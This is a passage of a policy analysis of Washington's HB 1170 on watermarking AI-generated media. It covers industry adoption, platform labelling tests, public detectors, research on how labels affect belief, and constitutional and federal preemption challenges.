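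The evidence on the other companies is older or less complete. In the 2025 audit, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator attached C2PA metadata. xAI and Midjourney attached ordinary metadata, and the researchers found no watermark from either. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, is adopting SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs as a partner alongside Apple, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI.

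### How much more the law asks for

HB 1170 requires very little that Google and OpenAI don't already do on their consumer services. Meta is probably in a similar position now that people can check for its watermark. xAI and Midjourney could have to do more if they still rely on plain metadata, which may not satisfy the law's rule on removal.

The biggest change should be for popular apps built on other companies' models. In the 2025 audit, 21 of the 30 such apps had no detectable mark. If courts treat an app's maker as the provider, any of those 21 with more than a million monthly users would have to start marking its output. The European and Californian rules already require most such apps to do this.

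Legal requirements seem to change what companies do. OpenAI announced its audio watermark on 31 July 2026, two days before the rules in California and the European Union took effect. Indicator reported that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after those rules applied. Companies can also limit marking to places that require it. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only for users in the European Union, where the law requires it, although developers elsewhere can switch the feature on.

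That makes HB 1170 somewhat more valuable as a backstop to California's law.

### Open models and small services

Freely downloadable models are a much larger gap. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face through the site's test pages, and none marked its pictures. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish some of the most popular models, supply watermarking software with some of their models. But the researchers couldn't find the watermark in many apps that use those models.

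Someone who runs a model on a home computer can usually skip the watermarking step. HB 1170 is unlikely to cover that person's pictures, and it doesn't apply to a website with 900,000 users that offers the same model. Counting the makers of such models as covered providers would help a little, but it wouldn't put marks on pictures from copies people have already downloaded.

Media made with developer versions of AI tools can also lack marks. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, a version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the C2PA metadata found in ordinary users' videos. OpenAI now marks most of what developers make with its image and audio models, but HB 1170's business-to-business exclusion would probably allow a company to omit both marks from a developer version.

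### What happens when people post marked files

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

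Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved. Whether a file was labelled depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it, so an ordinary user has no way to predict whether a label will appear.

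The Washington Post got an even worse result in an earlier test, when it uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that AI had made the video, and its notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. One video is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with Indicator's.

These tests measured whether a label appeared, not whether the mark survived. A platform can remove the metadata while the watermark stays in the pixels, or it can read the metadata and show users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the work on C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms did read the data but sometimes used it only internally. The low scores therefore show that people scrolling through a feed often couldn't benefit from the marks, but they don't prove that the marks were gone.

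HB 1170 doesn't address this problem, because it puts no duty on platforms. California's platform rules, which start in January 2027, are more likely to help.

Some marks also disappear after ordinary handling. The EBU reported that Meta's checker failed to identify some of the company's own images after Reuters cropped them in July 2026. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. The EBU itself found that Google's detector missed an AI image when someone photographed it on a screen. Good watermarks scored much higher in laboratory tests, but people who repost pictures also change them in ways that engineers didn't test.

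### Tools the public can use

A year ago, hardly anyone outside the companies could check for a watermark. By May 2026, people could use Google's Gemini chatbot, its Chrome browser and several of its search tools to check a file, according to Indicator. On 7 October, Google launched a separate public site for checking content from its own AI and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

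| Checker | Looks for marks from | File types | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google and some partners | Images, video, audio | Missed a photograph of a screen |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | Doesn't check video |
| Meta's checker | Meta | Images, video, audio | Missed some cropped images |
| TikTok's checker | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance apps | Images, video | Little outside testing so far |

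Google's site covers four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), and Apple's models should follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). This is better than having a separate checker for each company, but someone with a suspicious video would still have to try several sites. If none of them found anything, the video could still have come from a generator they don't cover.

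In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven didn't appear to have one. Among the companies that did, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. This is the easiest kind of test for a detector, because the company knows exactly which mark to look for.

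A positive result on OpenAI's page means that one of the company's tools probably processed the file, but the watermark doesn't show whether the tool generated the whole picture or only edited it. HB 1170 concerns creation and material alteration, and because the watermark follows any edit, however small, it doesn't show whether an edit was material. The C2PA record, if it survives, can supply the missing detail.

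### Wrong answers

The charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. The politicians could have been mistaken about how someone else had edited a picture, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong. Such errors are especially harmful in politics because they give opponents an apparently technical reason to dismiss a real photograph.

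Some problems have come from putting the detector inside a chatbot. The fact-checker Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same video, apparently because it mixed up results within one conversation. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a doctored picture that the White House had posted. Google couldn't replicate the first result. When the journalists tried again, asking for SynthID by name, Gemini gave a different answer and didn't mention SynthID. A separate checking page should avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on a chatbot to describe the result.

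### Whether people check

Making verification tools available helps little if people don't use them. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by May 2026, people had used Gemini's verification feature about 50 million times and Google had marked about 100 billion images and videos, which is about one check for every 2,000 marked items.

The ratio is only a rough guide. Most AI pictures never deceive anyone and don't need checking, and some of the checks were surely of camera photographs or other companies' output. One check of a widely shared fake can also help many people. The figures still make it unlikely that ordinary viewers routinely check what they see, and a mark can't affect what viewers believe if they don't look for it.

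If platforms read the marks and display labels, viewers don't have to do anything. The platforms' poor performance at this matters so much because the law regulates only generators.

### What labels do to belief

Researchers have mostly tested visible labels in mock social media feeds, not hidden marks that people must look up. Their results are therefore most relevant when a platform uses a hidden mark to display a visible label.

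In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. There were six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI-generated or human-made image. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places.

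Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, but only slightly. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of these posts with a label and 82.1% without one. The labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

The study measured the combined effect with a statistic called sensitivity:

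d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of true claims that a person believes, FA is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A score of zero means that a person believes true and false claims equally often. The average score was 0.47 without labels, which is roughly equivalent to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones. With labels it was 0.41, which is roughly equivalent to believing 40% of true claims and 25% of false ones.

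Labels made people slightly worse at telling truth from falsehood. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it isn't evidence that labels do serious harm, but it is a poor result for a measure meant to reduce deception. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, when it only described how the picture was made.

The experiment's design may overstate the importance of one side effect, distrust of true posts that use realistic AI images. The researchers couldn't find enough of these posts, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. News organisations rarely illustrate articles with such images, so this distrust probably has little effect on news for now.

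In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan instead measured whether people thought the event in a picture had really happened. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts, half with AI images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label. An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had almost the same effect.

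This result is more encouraging because recognising that a picture is artificial is closer to HB 1170's aim. An earlier American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which Pawelczyk and colleagues cite, found a reduction about half as large (0.14 standard deviations) for the same "AI-generated" wording.

Recognising AI content doesn't always change what people do next. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that labels about AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and that warnings about possible harm were better suited to discouraging them from sharing misinformation. In a study described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages with different authorship labels. Messages labelled as AI-generated were just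 as persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. Fake photographs may work differently, because a picture is often persuasive only if people think it is real.

### When unlabelled content gains credibility

People who see labels on some AI images may assume that anything without a label is real. Several experiments have found this effect, though it is more worrying in some than in others.

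In the German experiment, labelling some images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.019 on the same scale, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. But most of the increase seems to have come from real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Greater trust in real photographs is a benefit, so the experiment only weakly supports the fear that labels make unlabelled fakes more convincing. The researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle the question.

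*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments in which a total of 11,044 participants evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues found.

The more troubling result is the increase in belief in false claims paired with human-made photographs. HB 1170 does not require a mark on a real photograph of a crowd with a false caption. If labels make people less wary of unlabelled media, marking could make this older kind of deception slightly more effective.

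However, people also suspect that unlabelled images are AI-made. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed an unlabelled AI image, although every AI image had a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found similar suspicion among 2,870 British adults who saw a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who thought an image was AI-made rated the news outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels on the AI images did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the pictures' origins.

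Some people trust unmarked fakes too much, while others have stopped trusting genuine photographs. Better provenance for AI images can do little for the second group, because they need evidence that a photograph is real.

### False security and the value of partial coverage

Critics of marking can reasonably argue that a law covering only some generators gives people too much confidence. Governor Ferguson's promise that people would know "what is human-made" encourages this overconfidence. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn that users may overestimate how much labels protect them, and that people who want to deceive may avoid labels to make their posts more credible.

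The best reply is that marks don't have to work for every viewer. Journalists, platforms and investigators can look for them in the files that matter most, then tell everyone else what they find. Suppose that 80% of deceptive AI media comes from covered systems, that those systems mark 90% of it, and that half of the marks survive sharing. These numbers are invented, but they show why the person checking makes such a difference:

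- A fact-checker who tests every file finds a mark in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of the fakes.
- If one ordinary viewer in 50 checks, a mark exposes the fake in only 0.7% of viewings.

A tool that exposes a third of fakes would be very useful to a newsroom, particularly because the alternatives are weak. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) tested detectors that judge a file by its appearance and found that most missed AI edits to real photographs. Most also judged an altered White House picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis to be real. A surviving watermark could reveal such an edit even when nothing looks wrong.

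The same invented figures show why finding no mark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Of 100 suspicious pictures, 50 are AI-made, and a checker finds marks in 18 of those. Of the remaining 82 pictures, 32 are AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 39%, so anyone who treats the remaining pictures as genuine will often be wrong.

Companies could make their tools more useful to professionals. OpenAI lets software check files automatically and offers higher limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators, while Google's public site bars bulk queries. HB 1170 doesn't require companies to offer automatic checks or higher limits.

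The wording of results also matters. OpenAI tells users on its page that a file without a detected mark could still have come from its tools, which is much safer than calling the file "real". Labels for authentic content might help too. YouTube can label a video "captured with a camera" if its C2PA record confirms this. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on news headlines in which adding "Verified" labels to some items removed the extra trust that people had given to unlabelled ones. A "Verified" label gives people a reason to trust a particular item, so they are less likely to treat the lack of a warning on another as meaningful. HB 1170 doesn't require marks on authentic photographs, so any such system in Washington will depend on camera makers, platforms and California's law.

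## Free speech and federal law objections

HB 1170 would be invalid if it violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce too heavily or conflicted with federal law. The free speech objection is currently the most serious. Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI rules, and a 2023 Supreme Court decision makes the commerce argument hard to win.

### John Coleman's argument

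John Coleman is legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. Coleman testified against HB 1170 in January 2025 and again in January and February 2026. The Washington State Legislature's reports combine the opponents' testimony without attributing each point to a witness. But their free speech points closely match FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, which names HB 1170, and Coleman's *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (2026), written testimony to Kentucky legislators. The argument has four steps:

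1. AI is a tool for expression, so a picture that someone makes with it is that person's speech.
2. A marking law forces a government message into that speech.
3. The message isn't an ordinary commercial disclosure, because most of these pictures don't advertise anything.
4. A court must therefore apply a demanding standard, and a law that covers nearly all AI-made media can't meet it.

At the February hearing, opponents said that, unlike a nutrition label, the bill required the government's message to be "embedded inside user speech". Supporters replied that the bill was "a disclosure of truthful content" and didn't restrict anything. That reply is incomplete because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel true statements as well as opinions. After the January hearing, the Seattle Times columnist Dudley (2026), in *A golden opportunity for Washington to lead on AI policy*,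 called the concern about noncommercial speech "reasonable".

### How the argument fits the enacted law

All of this testimony concerned versions of the bill that included the detection tool, the optional visible label and the detailed hidden notice. Senators later removed them, which weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

The claim that an AI picture can be its user's speech is convincing. Someone who asks a generator for a cartoon mocking the governor expresses an opinion, just as someone who draws the cartoon does. But HB 1170 places its duty on the company. The user doesn't have to say anything and may delete the mark. Coleman cites *Wooley v. Maynard*, the 1977 case in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on a licence plate. HB 1170 doesn't punish users for removing the mark, but it requires companies to make removal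 difficult, so many users will be left with the mark whether they want it or not.

Coleman also relies on the right to speak anonymously. HB 1170 handles this well, because the mark has to identify the company whose system made the picture but doesn't have to identify the person who asked for it.

It is less clear whether the mark is a "government message". The Washington State Legislature prescribed no wording, and a company could argue about whether a signal that only software can read is speech at all. FIRE says compelled speech includes "even just metadata". This seems the safer assumption, because the law requires the data to convey whether the provider's system made or materially altered the file, even if the company would rather not say.

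Because the mark is invisible, it places little burden on users, but websites can use it to add a visible "AI" label. At the first hearing, opponents warned of "bias against AI-generated speech", according to the Washington State Legislature's report. Experiments have since found that labels do make people less willing to believe true posts with AI images. However, this harm comes more directly from the website that displays the label than from the state.

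The hardest question is whether the mark is a commercial disclosure. Courts often describe commercial speech as speech that proposes a transaction, which a satirical cartoon doesn't do. The state would answer that the relevant speech is the mark, a company's factual statement about its own product. FIRE accepts that the government may require country-of-origin labels on meat, and a provenance mark is also a statement of origin. But shoppers read the meat label before deciding what to buy, while a person checking a suspicious picture usually isn't buying anything from the AI company.

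### Three standards of review

The answer largely determines how strictly a court will examine the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three standards for laws that compel speech. Courts name the two more lenient standards after the Supreme Court cases that established them.

| Standard | Where courts apply it | What the state must show |
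|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures | A reasonable relationship to a substantial interest, without undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other rules on commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |

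Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*, and few laws survive strict scrutiny.

Until 2018, courts usually reviewed factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres give notices about their services. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notices concerned abortion, a controversial subject. Companies now argue that other required disclosures are controversial too.

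The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Washington and California, has sometimes accepted free speech objections to disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content. The reports had to address categories such as hate speech and misinformation, so the court held that they weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It did the same with a law that required online services to assess whether their products exposed children to harmful content. But in 2019 it upheld a local rule that required shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones, even though people disagreed about the danger.

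HB 1170 looks more like the phone warning than the reports. A company knows whether its own system made a file and doesn't have to judge whether the file is harmful or misleading. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more willing to accept disclosures that explain how a product works than those that condemn it.

The Senate may have made the law easier to defend by deleting the bill's statement of purpose, which mentioned misinformation, one of the politically charged topics in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Governor Ferguson also mentioned misinformation when promoting the law, but a court would start with the enacted text. However, the deletion also left the act without a statement of the problem it addresses, which the state's lawyers could have used to answer FIRE's complaint that the bill wasn't "aimed at any specific problem".

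### The case over California's training data law

The most relevant pending case is xAI's challenge to California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block that law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the *Zauderer* test because he considered the summaries too far removed from the misleading advertising at issue in *Zauderer*. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

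xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. In July, California's attorney general called the required information "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Free speech organisations don't all share FIRE's view of AI disclosure laws. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute describes its own brief in the case, which argues that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

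A victory for California's training data law would help Washington somewhat. The information in HB 1170's marks is simpler than a summary of training data, so it is easier to call factual. But Judge Bernal's reason for treating the summaries as commercial speech fits HB 1170 less well, because its marks mostly inform viewers, not customers. If the Ninth Circuit requires a close link to a purchase, HB 1170 could face strict scrutiny even if California's law doesn't.

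HB 1170 would very likely survive under *Zauderer*. It would probably also survive under *Central Hudson*, though the state would need evidence that marks help people. Fact-checkers can already use them, but ordinary viewers seldom do. FIRE adds that marking may make unmarked fakes more believable, but experiments so far support this only weakly. The state could answer the objection that the law goes too far by pointing out that it requires no visible label and demands only what is reasonable.

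The law would probably fail strict scrutiny because it requires marks on harmless cartoons and jingles, which a narrower law could leave out, and exempts smaller generators that can make equally convincing fakes. Given the ruling on training data, courts seem most likely to apply the less demanding *Central Hudson* test, so the law is more likely than not to survive. The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's appeal could change that prediction.

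### Rulings on deepfake laws

Some opponents of AI regulation cite court decisions against deepfake laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by a satirist, a federal district court blocked a California law on deceptive election media, temporarily in 2024 and permanently in 2025. That law restricted what people could publish about politics. HB 1170 doesn't forbid anyone from making or sharing a picture, and it doesn't require a court to decide whether a political video is deceptive. California's loss in *Kohls* therefore doesn't mean that a state would lose a case about a marking requirement.

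Part of the ruling is still relevant because, as Coleman notes, the court also rejected the California law's disclosure requirements. Those requirements applied to political content, while HB 1170 applies equally to every subject, so it is less likely to single out political speech. But that breadth also makes it harder for the state to describe the law as a tailored response to deception.

Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals for AI regulation would fail strict scrutiny, giving as examples bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. Both bans limit the content a system may give its users, which HB 1170 doesn't do. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images, differs from HB 1170 in the same way. xAI has challenged that ban, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company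 in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

xAI's California lawsuit is easy to mistake for a challenge to that state's marking rules, because lawyers describe both laws as AI transparency measures. It concerns only the training data law. Sokhansanj and Arnold's review of the field mentions no suit against HB 1170 or California's AI Transparency Act, though it isn't a complete list of cases.

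A company could try to challenge HB 1170 before February 2027 if it faced a credible threat of enforcement. The largest companies have little reason to, since they already mark most of their output and California requires more. A user would have trouble showing a court that the law harms them, because it imposes no duty on users.

### The claim that one state can't set rules for the country

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, a principle called the dormant commerce clause. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House's executive order on state AI laws, makes the related claim that some of these laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

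HB 1170 doesn't discriminate against out-of-state companies, because it treats a company in Seattle the same as one in San Francisco. Opponents would have to rely on the law's effects outside Washington. A company can't easily mark files for one state only, so the law may in practice apply to pictures made across the country.

The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so producers argued that California was setting farming rules for the whole country. The Court held that large practical effects in other states do not by themselves make a law invalid.

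Most of the justices left in place another test, under which a law can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. HB 1170 would probably survive this test because adding metadata costs little, the law requires only what is commercially reasonable, and most covered companies already have to do more under Californian and European rules. An opponent would have to show that Washington's law adds to the burden of those rules.

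A bigger weakness is that the duty has no geographic limit. California's pork law governed sales inside California, but HB 1170, read literally, also covers files that people make and share entirely outside Washington. *Ross* did not approve state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A court could solve this by applying HB 1170 only to content with some link to Washington, so it is more likely to narrow the law than to strike it down.

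### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, three months before Ferguson signed HB 1170. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a law regulates interstate commerce unconstitutionally, that existing federal law overrides it or that it is "otherwise unlawful", according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The order also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

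An executive order can't repeal a state law. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains.

The Commerce Department's list had to include state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that compel AI companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025). HB 1170 doesn't fit the first description, because a mark adds accurate data to a picture without changing what it shows. It does compel a disclosure, so whether it fits the second depends on the same First Amendment question that courts have yet to settle. ZwillGen considered transparency requirements a likely target, but the White House has said it won't target state laws that protect consumers or prevent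 fraud, which is how Washington would describe HB 1170.

The order has produced much less than it called for. The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that it had not appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late November review of federal attempts to override state laws, doesn't mention a published list. The delay also affected the Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a national AI disclosure standard only after the Commerce Department had identified the laws. That standard could have been the order's most direct threat to HB 1170, if the commission has the legal power to impose one on AI companies.

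Accounts of the task force's litigation conflict. Broadband Breakfast refers to a Justice Department suit over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law about algorithmic discrimination. But *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law under the order, or of withholding money. In any case, Colorado replaced its act on 14 May before a court ruled, so the dispute set no precedent.

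In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal consumer protection law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Even if the FTC is right, HB 1170 seems unlikely to conflict with federal law. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and a truthful statement of a picture's origin doesn't deceive anyone.

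The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate cases about the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its work is separate from the campaign against state laws.

### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding HB 1170 or state AI rules in general. Several proposals would override state AI rules generally, but most of those now under discussion would probably not affect a requirement to mark AI content.

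The broadest proposal, from a House committee in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing any law "addressing artificial intelligence" for ten years, which would have blocked HB 1170. Washington Attorney General Nick Brown, who will enforce HB 1170, joined 39 other attorneys general in opposing the ban, according to his office. Congress rejected the proposal.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Because the draft also barred enforcement, it could have affected laws already in force.

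HB 1170 probably falls outside that wording, because it regulates what happens to a file after a finished system produces it. A company can add a signed record or a watermark without changing how it trains its model. A company could argue that the law regulates development because it applies to whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system. That phrase describes who must comply, not what the law regulates, but a court might accept the argument if the final bill defined "development" broadly. The draft drew harsh criticism from both parties.

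The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Marking pictures is a kind of transparency, but it reveals a picture's origin rather than a model's risks, and it involves neither audits nor incident reports. The federal bill also preserves generally applicable laws. That exception might not protect HB 1170, which borrows the penalties of a general consumer law but creates a duty specifically for AI companies.

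On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would be safer for HB 1170, since Washington's law would be the more protective one if the federal law didn't require marks. If both laws required them, the result would depend on who compared the laws and how. For example, a federal rule that required a watermark and a public checker could replace HB 1170 while giving people in Washington more protection than they have now.

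The Senate proposal is harder to assess because its negotiators had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it in September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty to prevent catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The draft would also override state AI laws. HB 1170 would be unaffected if the override covered only state laws on catastrophic risk, but if it covered all state AI laws, nothing in the federal law as described would replace HB 1170's marks.

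Some members of Congress want a national marking rule instead. According to S&P Global (2026), the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, reintroduced in April, would require machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and the FTC would enforce it. Such a law could make HB 1170 largely redundant even if it left state laws in force.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, a few weeks before HB 1170 takes effect. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading House bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules, which makes a sweeping ban on state AI rules less likely soon. Until Congress overrides HB 1170 or a court rules against it, companies should plan to comply by 1 February.
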